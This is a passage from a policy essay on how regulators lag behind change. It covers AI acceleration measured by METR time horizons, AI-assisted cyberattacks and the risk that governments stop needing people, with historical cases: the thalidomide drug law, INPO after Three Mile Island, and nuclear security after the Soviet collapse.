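An institution's current performance is a poor guide to whether it is in a spiral. In the example with *r* = 0.12, the institution that eventually fails and the one that survives have almost the same health for the first ten years. Performance can even fall because rebuilding has begun. Suppose an office with 20 qualified inspectors loses eight and hires eight trainees. If each trainee needs two years of training and takes up a quarter of an experienced inspector's time, the 12 remaining inspectors can do the ordinary work of only ten until the training ends.

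Whether repair is speeding up or slowing down matters more. In this office, trainees replace an average of four qualified inspectors a year. If overwork drives out more than four a year, the number of qualified inspectors will keep falling despite the hiring. Tracking how long an agency takes to correct a known fault, or to fill a vacancy with a qualified person, would reveal the problem sooner than counting its employees. These times can also lengthen because an agency has more work to do. NNSA, for instance, had gone from one warhead modernisation programme to seven before the cuts began.

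It is easier to tell whether an agency can recover once the outside pressure stops. If people stop leaving and the agency trains replacements faster than it loses experienced staff, the damage was a setback. Earlier departures are causing new ones if overworked staff keep resigning and too few experienced people remain to train their replacements. GAO found that hiring at NNSA was limited until the end of 2025, so the staffing figures for 2026 and 2027 should provide some evidence. A separate GAO review of the agency's workforce planning is due in early 2027.

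## Artificial intelligence and the speed of institutional change

AI is a dangerous technology that needs its own regulators, and it also changes the conditions in which every other regulator works.

The rules of the Federal Select Agent Program are based on the assumption that people able to grow anthrax are trained staff in registered laboratories. An AI model that could coach an untrained person through the same work would make the program's safeguards less useful, even though they would all still be in place. The program does not regulate AI models, so another institution would have to fix the problem. AI can also affect a regulator when nobody misuses it. The Trump administration wants new reactors partly to supply AI with electricity, which adds to the pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license them quickly.

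A budget dispute or a coup usually affects one agency or one country, so other agencies or countries can send money or experts. AI may change conditions for many regulators at once, in which case none of them would have much help to spare.

### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. But people cannot think, learn or talk things over ten times faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. Because of this mismatch in speed, called *asymmetric acceleration*, events could happen in a different order as well as sooner.

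To show the effect of faster technological change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that technology changed as much between 1925 and 2025 as it really did, but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

The lag model gives the same result. An institution's steady lag is *r*/*a*, the speed of change divided by the adaptation rate. The lag stays the same if both increase tenfold, but if only *r* does, a trivial lag of 0.08 becomes 0.8 and the institution's health falls from almost 1 to 0.6.

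Crises would be shorter too. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

Fixed schedules may have already caused delays in an emergency. In 2020, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to consider the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after its makers announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The notice gives outsiders time to prepare, but if technology moved ten times faster, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months.

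Research would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. This is a problem for regulators, who often need slow experiments to learn whether a product is harmful. A company might design a new chemical in a week, while a study of its effects on workers' lungs would still take years.

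MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster progress would make decisions harder, and that people should therefore prepare some of them in advance. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, since it could also bring cures and prosperity sooner.

### Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

AI models already help researchers find better training methods, which lead to better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the conditions under which this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or the number of researchers.

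The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests. Suppose that a model one point higher on the index raises research effort by a fraction *s*. By one rough estimate, a 1 percent increase in research effort makes training methods about 1 percent more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. One point therefore leads to 6.5*s* further points. This feedback loop sustains itself if 6.5*s* is greater than 1, so *s* must exceed about 15 percent.

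The best available figures suggest that *s* is lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so each point would lead to a little under 0.6 further points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

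Below the threshold, the loop still magnifies growth from other sources, especially more computing power. Data centres need land, electricity and the tolerance of their neighbours, so ordinary institutions have some control over the pace of that growth. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind if AI progress became self-sustaining. They add that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. A temporary advantage gives its holder a strong motive to do so. For example, a company might have an advantage worth 5 units a year for two years. If it spends half of the total on placing allies at its regulator and shaping the rules, and those rules are then worth 1 unit a year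 for 20 years, it gives up 5 units and gains 20.

Staggered terms of office help protect a regulator from a faction that holds power only briefly. They protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals, because a faction that controlled appointments for two years could normally have filled only two of the five seats.

### How fast is AI changing?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

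Trump gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to rewrite its regulations, which is quick for an American regulator. If the length of tasks AI models can do doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours, so they would then be able to do tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) takes an average of 93 months per standard, long enough for nearly 26 doublings, or growth of about 60 million times. That last figure is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how slow rulemaking is compared with AI progress at that rate.

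Task length doesn't measure danger or social change. A model could learn to write much longer programs without getting better at helping someone grow a virus, and a capable model that nobody uses has no effect on laboratories or courts. Some rules would also remain sound however many times task length doubled. A ban on keeping anthrax in an unregistered laboratory would make just as much sense after 32-fold growth, whereas a safety test built around one-hour tasks would be useless.

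Difficulty also does not rise evenly with each tenfold increase in task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Errors of up to 10 percent could still put the 32-fold figure anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

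AI may perform much worse at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam discusses the objection that some real requests may be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. Still, regulators concerned with AI in ordinary workplaces should probably pay more attention to such data than to benchmarks.

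Even specialists find the trend hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR had made its tasks harder by then.

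### Evidence from inside a laboratory

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

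When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

If conditions for regulators did follow AI research, regulators would lag further behind. In the exponential version of the lag model, an institution's lag is *g*/(*g* + *a*) of the total change. With *a* at 0.2 a year, doubling the growth rate *g* from 0.1 to 0.2 raises that share from a third to a half.

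The assessment also showed how an outside evaluator can fall behind. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, which is about the time the time horizon takes to double.

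### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Within months, AI-assisted cybercrime seems to have changed the conditions under which one regulator works. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times as many per day. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the reports alone cannot show how many.

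CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a similar rise since September. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

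Attacks increased much faster than any agency could hire investigators or write rules. But the existing advice was still sound, so the lag was mostly in organisations adopting it. Monthly updates would have done little for companies that had ignored the earlier advice.

### When institutions no longer need people

Even a regulator that kept up with technology could lose its reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's labour and consent. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and avoid provoking them. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to people, who would also have less power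 to pressure them.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that economic and political elites might undo reforms such as public education once they no longer need skilled workers. It presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

Suppose a government loses 3 units by keeping a strict safety rule. It gains 4 units from the rule because it depends on healthy workers and taxpayers, and 2 because voters would punish it for an accident. If AI reduces the first gain to 0.5, the total gain falls from 6 to 2.5. This is less than the loss of 3, so the government no longer has enough reason to keep the rule. It would keep the rule only if the gain due to voters rose above 2.5.

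Slowing AI down would not be enough to prevent this. The rule loses its support once the government's dependence on people drops below a certain level, however gradually that happens. This is bifurcation-induced tipping rather than rate-induced tipping. More time would help only if people used it to strengthen elections, courts and other means of control that do not depend on their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to *rentier states*, which live largely on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for it to do so. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil did harm democracy after governments took control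 of the income from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so democratic institutions can sometimes outlast the state's dependence on its citizens' taxes, which helped to create them.

Rulers who depend on people's labour do not always treat them well. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that Russian landowners forced peasants into serfdom because workers were scarce. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Both examples suggest that organised political power matters more than Kulveit and colleagues imply. They would answer that AI could weaken this power as well, by helping governments predict and suppress protest.

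Automation could weaken or strengthen the reporting of laboratory accidents in a similar way. The technician with the contaminated needle had her own health and conscience as reasons to report. A robot that did her job would have neither, so the company that owned it would decide whether to report. But the robot could record every spill. If the penalty for hiding an accident is 50 and the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the company's expected penalty is only 1. It would rise to nearly 50 if inspectors could read the robot's records directly. But if the company could edit the records first, inspectors might learn less than they do now.

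### The case that society will absorb AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it throughout. They distinguish between inventing new methods, creating useful products, and organisations slowly learning to use those products. Benchmarks mostly measure the methods, but a hospital regulator has to deal with what hospitals use.

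They expect this last process to be limited by the speed at which people and organisations can change. Factories took almost 40 years to benefit greatly from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Users also have good reason to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

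Recent evidence partly supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. AI also has trouble with work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

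If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the *r* that matters to most regulators is how fast organisations adopt AI, and they could adopt it far more slowly than it improves. Existing agencies would then have time to learn from early accidents and revise their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour *resilience* over trying to stop AI from spreading. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Better security practice, for example, helps against attackers whichever model they use.

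Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are much more concerned about catastrophe but concede a similar point. They define a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, and note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be.

The slow-diffusion argument is weaker for deliberate attacks. Criminals can use a new tool without the approval, training and insurance that a hospital needs before relying on it. The first person to use AI to make a pathogen could do as much harm as the thousandth. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military AI, so it offers little reassurance about nuclear command.

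Their argument also depends on regulatory institutions, whose strength is in question. AI spreads slowly through medicine and aviation partly because regulators require evidence that it is safe. If a government removed those requirements to win a race with a foreign rival, AI could spread faster just as its regulators became weaker.

### What regulators have gained from AI so far

AI could also increase *a* by helping regulators draft rules, choose whom to inspect and anticipate new hazards. The best evidence is on inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) measured the effect of OSHA inspections by studying workplaces from a list of dangerous ones, some of which OSHA had chosen at random to inspect. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. The paper estimated that OSHA could have prevented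 more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would help most.

This is an estimate of what would have happened, because OSHA did not try the method. The method also relies on injuries being common enough for a model to find patterns in them. The select agent program recorded only nine losses in 2024, so a model would have little to learn from. It could still look for patterns in the program's far more numerous reports of small releases.

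There is less evidence about AI's effect on paperwork. In May 2025, an FDA official said that AI let him finish in minutes some review tasks that had taken three days. Two months later, CNN reported that staff had seen the agency's AI assistant cite studies that did not exist. If someone has to check every reference, that work would take up most of the time saved on a first draft. Neither account measured whether the agency made faster or better decisions.

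Forecasting could help most, because a regulator that foresaw a hazard could start work before the lag appeared. But Cotra's experience shows how hard it is to forecast AI itself, and METR's test suggests that models are still poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

### Steps that lose their value when they are faster

Faster analysis cannot shorten a procedure below the time its other steps take. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of OSHA's 93 months for a standard go on research, economic analysis and drafting, and 33 on consultation, hearings and other steps that involve outsiders. If AI made the first group ten times faster, a standard would take 39 months. Even if AI reduced that group to nothing, a standard would take 33 months, and *a* could not rise above about 0.36 a year. If change kept accelerating while *a* was capped, the agency would eventually fall further and further behind.

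Agencies could shorten consultation too, but consultation is meant to let people find out about a proposal, work out how it would affect them and object. AI can translate a proposal, summarise thousands of comments or help a small business write one, but it cannot agree to a rule on the business's behalf. It can also make the comments less informative. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to send 1,001 fake comments about a health insurance proposal to a federal website. These were more than half of all the comments submitted, and volunteers could not reliably tell them from real ones. Weiss later told the officials and withdrew them.

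Appeals also need time, as Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme showed. From 2016, the government used automated calculations to accuse people of having received too much in benefits. The number of cases checked rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The calculations spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The system used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but it shows the danger of making accusations up to 50 times faster without expanding the capacity to hear appeals to match.

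Regulators can avoid some of this delay by completing the slow steps early. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend designing institutions before rapid change begins. Legislators could debate now what a developer must do if its model passes a particular test, and leave only the testing for later. The public would have time to object, and the rule could take effect within days of a model passing the test. Choosing the right test is difficult, since one that seems sensible today may be obsolete by the time it is needed.

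They could also let a regulator act first and have a court hear appeals soon afterwards. For example, an order to suspend a dangerous AI service might expire after 90 days unless an independent court upheld it. A developer suspended unfairly would lose at most three months, and at the current pace measured by METR, the court would rule before time horizons doubled again.

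## When upheaval has strengthened control

Shocks can strengthen regulators as well as damage them. American companies have to prove that a new medicine works before they sell it, for example, because a disaster abroad ended a deadlock in Congress. Such cases are the best evidence against step 3 of the argument, that most unplanned moves away from a working arrangement make it worse. But many other disasters changed nothing, so the reforms that succeeded need an explanation.

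### How a disaster opens the way to reform

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore a problem for years and then suddenly act on it. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his answer as three separate streams. Public attention jumps from one problem to another. Specialists slowly work out solutions and test them on colleagues until they seem practical and affordable. Elections and shifts in the public mood give politicians a motive to act or take it away. A major reform needs all three at once, in a brief period that Kingdon called a *policy window*, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

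Attention fades faster than specialists can write a good law, so the solution usually has to exist before the disaster. If attention halved every six months after an accident, about 70 percent of it would remain at the final vote on a bill that was already drafted and took three months to pass, compared with about 6 percent for a bill that took two years to write and pass.

Thomas Birkland later defined the kind of disaster that might open a window, a potential *focusing event*, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms or threatens a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, which broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The paper argues that Covid-19 did not fit the definition because it spread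 gradually across the world and experts had expected a pandemic.

A shock may also weaken the people who have kept an issue off the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who decides it. When a monopoly breaks down, a policy that has not changed for decades can change suddenly.

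Many disasters lead to no such jump. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows, which depend more on accumulated experience. They add that a new law does not prove that policymakers have learned anything, since it may only send more money to existing programmes. Kingdon's theory is also hard to test, because anyone can point to a window after a reform has passed. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can define the theory's parts precisely enough to measure their effects.

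### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the high prices and exaggerated advertising of medicines. At the time, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Kefauver wanted to change these rules and lower prices. His first bill did not win enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

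In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the company had supplied too little evidence of safety. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe deformities in newborn babies. Merrell had already given it to about 1,200 American doctors for trials. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of patients who received it at about 20,000, at least 207 of them pregnant. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) counts 17 affected births in the United States, compared with thousands elsewhere.

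The American press took up the thalidomide story in July 1962. Kefauver reintroduced his bill with new provisions that the FDA had drafted and without most of its price measures. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that the bill would have become law without thalidomide.

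The law required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Companies also had to report serious side effects, and most people in trials had to give informed consent. Congress told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone also worked. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that about a third of them did not. The review was 98 percent complete by 1984, more than two decades after Congress ordered it.

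The law also greatly reduced the supply of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated that without the law there would have been about 41 a year. He used an equation much like the one for adaptation lag, in which companies each year close about two-thirds of the gap between the number of drugs they want to sell and the number already available. He concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

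His equation uses only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But a comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

It is harder to show that the law Congress passed after thalidomide made medicines safer. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that Congress responded to a safety failure with a rule about effectiveness. The FDA could already have rejected thalidomide under the 1938 law, and Hooper and Henderson know of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since the change. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* criticizes the newer law for entrenching animal testing, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects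 in the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

Hooper and Henderson go too far when they say the law had almost nothing to do with the tragedy, because thalidomide reached Americans through poorly supervised trials and the law gave the FDA control over trials. Still, the law's measured benefit is in drug effectiveness, and the reform that passed was largely the one Kefauver already had ready. When a disaster makes reform possible, whatever proposal is ready can pass, whether or not it addresses that disaster.

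### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar fault and recovered from it, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

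That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants, and reports the results confidentially to the company's managers. Plants report their safety incidents to INPO, which analyses them and shares the lessons with other plants. Matthew Bunn's *Beyond Crises* describes how later inspections check whether plants have applied those lessons.

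The companies had a reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Suppose neglecting training saves a company $1 million a year but raises its yearly chance of an accident by one in a thousand. An accident would cost that company $500 million and each of 49 others $100 million. The company's own expected loss from neglect is only $500,000 a year, less than it saves. But the others' expected loss is $4.9 million a year, so they would gain by paying for inspectors to stop it.

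The industry's record improved. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant in the early 1980s had shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the typical figure was zero. Workers' typical radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level, and plants produced 91 percent of their maximum output, up from 63 percent.

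Other factors besides INPO contributed to the improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also demanded better training and control rooms after the accident, and companies gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. Some of the worst-performing plants closed. Later, competition between electricity producers made every unplanned shutdown more expensive. Every American nuclear company joined INPO, so its effect cannot be isolated by comparing members with non-members.

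INPO's inspections did not always work either. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than two decades, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

### Complacency in quiet years

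Long periods of calm can also weaken control. Bunn argues that complacency has been a more important cause of poor nuclear security than political turmoil, and his main example is the United States.

In the 1950s and most of the 1960s, the American government had no rules on how private companies should guard material that could make a nuclear bomb. Officials assumed that companies would protect it because it was valuable. A plant at West Valley, New York, held enough plutonium for many bombs but had one guard during the day and none at night. In the mid-1960s, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can also make a bomb. Bunn thinks it more likely than not that senior managers had stolen it for Israel.

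Security then improved in bursts. The government issued its first, weak rules for private companies by 1970. It issued stronger ones in 1973, after an armed group attacked the Munich Olympics and showed what a well-trained team could do in a rich, stable country. After a review in 1985, the Energy Department spent an estimated $1.5 billion on better protection, but its security budgets began to fall again within a few years. The government tightened security again in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

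Companies and officials resisted every improvement, however weak the existing protection was. Yet several bursts of improvement came from congressional investigations and security tests, without an attack or theft. A regulator can therefore get some of the benefit of a shock without the damage. For instance, if readiness declines by 10 percent a year, it will fall to 35 percent of its starting level over ten quiet years. A realistic test every two years that fully restores readiness would keep it above 80 percent.

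### Stolen uranium after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, control of its uranium and plutonium weakened before outside help strengthened it. The Soviet Union had relied on closed cities, secret police and guarded borders, and many facilities had therefore never kept an exact inventory. When those controls weakened and wages stopped arriving, staff had motive and opportunity to steal.

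In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. He took a little at a time, so that the thefts looked like the normal losses the institute's accounts allowed for. Police caught him by chance when they arrested some of his acquaintances for stealing batteries.

Bunn gives quantities for six cases of more than 100 grams between 1992 and 1995. All but the Podolsk theft come from the records of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA):

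| Date | Place | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| May 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | 150 g of highly enriched uranium |
| March 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | 2.97 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| August 1994 | Munich airport, Germany | 363 g of plutonium |
| December 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | 2.73 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| June 1995 | Moscow, Russia | 1.7 kg of highly enriched uranium |

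The six cases involved about 9 kilograms of uranium and a third of a kilogram of plutonium in total. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the part of the uranium that matters for a bomb, or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the six cases amount to less than one bomb's worth. Bunn also mentions two thefts from Russian naval facilities in 1993, but not how much the thieves took. Nobody knows what share of the stolen material the police found. If they recovered only a quarter of the uranium, thieves would have taken about 36 kilograms. The demand may have been partly artificial, since German agents posing as buyers had helped to arrange the Munich deal.

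Bunn says that thefts of nuclear material have not occurred "in the midst of political turmoil". That is true if turmoil means a coup or fighting in the streets. But the thefts followed the end of a state, the opening of its borders and the collapse of its wages, which are the changes in operating conditions that the disruption argument is about. The most dangerous time for nuclear material may therefore come after the crisis, when the rest of the world is no longer paying attention.

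### Uranium in Kazakhstan and scientists without pay

When Kazakhstan became independent, it inherited about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some two dozen bombs, at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The Soviet navy had meant to use it as submarine fuel. The plant was not secure enough to protect it, and Kazakhstan's government told the United States about the uranium and agreed to give it up.

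In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans flew to the plant in secret. They spent about six weeks repacking the uranium into containers safe for transport, and in November three military cargo planes took it to Tennessee. The United States paid Kazakhstan roughly $25 million in money and aid. The operation, known as Project Sapphire, removed more than 60 times as much uranium as all the seizures in the table combined.

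Knowledge was harder to remove. Weapons scientists who had been among the most privileged people in the Soviet Union went months without pay. At a Moscow airport in late 1992, Russian security officers stopped a group of missile specialists on their way to North Korea. In 1996, Vladimir Nechai, director of one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, killed himself while his staff were waiting for their wages.

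The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a science centre in Moscow to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research. To find out whether such help worked, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. In 2005 they reported that about one in five would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing.

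The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and far fewer are known to have gone. The grants may also have gone to people who already had better contacts in the West and less reason to look elsewhere. Money sometimes went to the wrong people as well. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined a similar Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid in a sample of projects had never claimed any experience with weapons.

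### What the Nunn-Lugar programme did

The main American response, the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, is a good example of a policy window. In the autumn of 1991, Congress rejected a plan to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. But specialists at Harvard, including Ashton Carter, had just finished a study of what could happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Nunn and Lugar used the study to persuade colleagues to support a narrower plan, and the Senate approved up to $400 million by 86 votes to 8. The president signed the law in December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

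Spending started slowly while the governments negotiated terms, but the Defense Department spent roughly $8 billion on the programme over the next two decades. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles, 500 missile silos, 155 bombers and more than 30 submarines. It helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan give up all the warheads on their territory by the end of 1996. The Energy Department separately paid for fences, alarms and accounting systems at sites that held uranium and plutonium.

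Some of this would have happened anyway, since Russia could not afford to maintain so many ageing missiles and had agreed to cuts under the START treaty. The programme probably made the work faster and safer, but the totals are not enough to tell by how much.

Outsiders mostly supplied money and equipment, including railway cars for moving warheads and machines for cutting up missiles. They also gave officials from former enemies regular reasons to meet. They could not replace the Russian guards and engineers who knew the weapons, but most of them stayed in their jobs. In the model of an institution that loses its ability to adapt, *m* is the share of lost capacity that outsiders replace. Here *m* was high for fences and low for anything Russia considered secret. American staff never gained proper access to the warhead assembly plants or the military's biological laboratories.

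The programme also had no way to verify what happened to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. It spent almost $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel, only to find that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. Some stolen material may still be in circulation. Bunn reports that smugglers arrested in Moldova in 2011 had 4.4 grams of weapons-grade uranium and claimed to have access to nine kilograms.

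### Why the programme ended in Russia

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the programme's underlying agreement, which expired the following June. The country had grown much richer and no longer wanted to be treated as a recipient of aid. Its officials objected to terms that protected American contractors from liability for accidents and disliked giving foreigners access to military sites. A narrower agreement allowed some work on nuclear security to continue. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions, Russia ended most of that work too.

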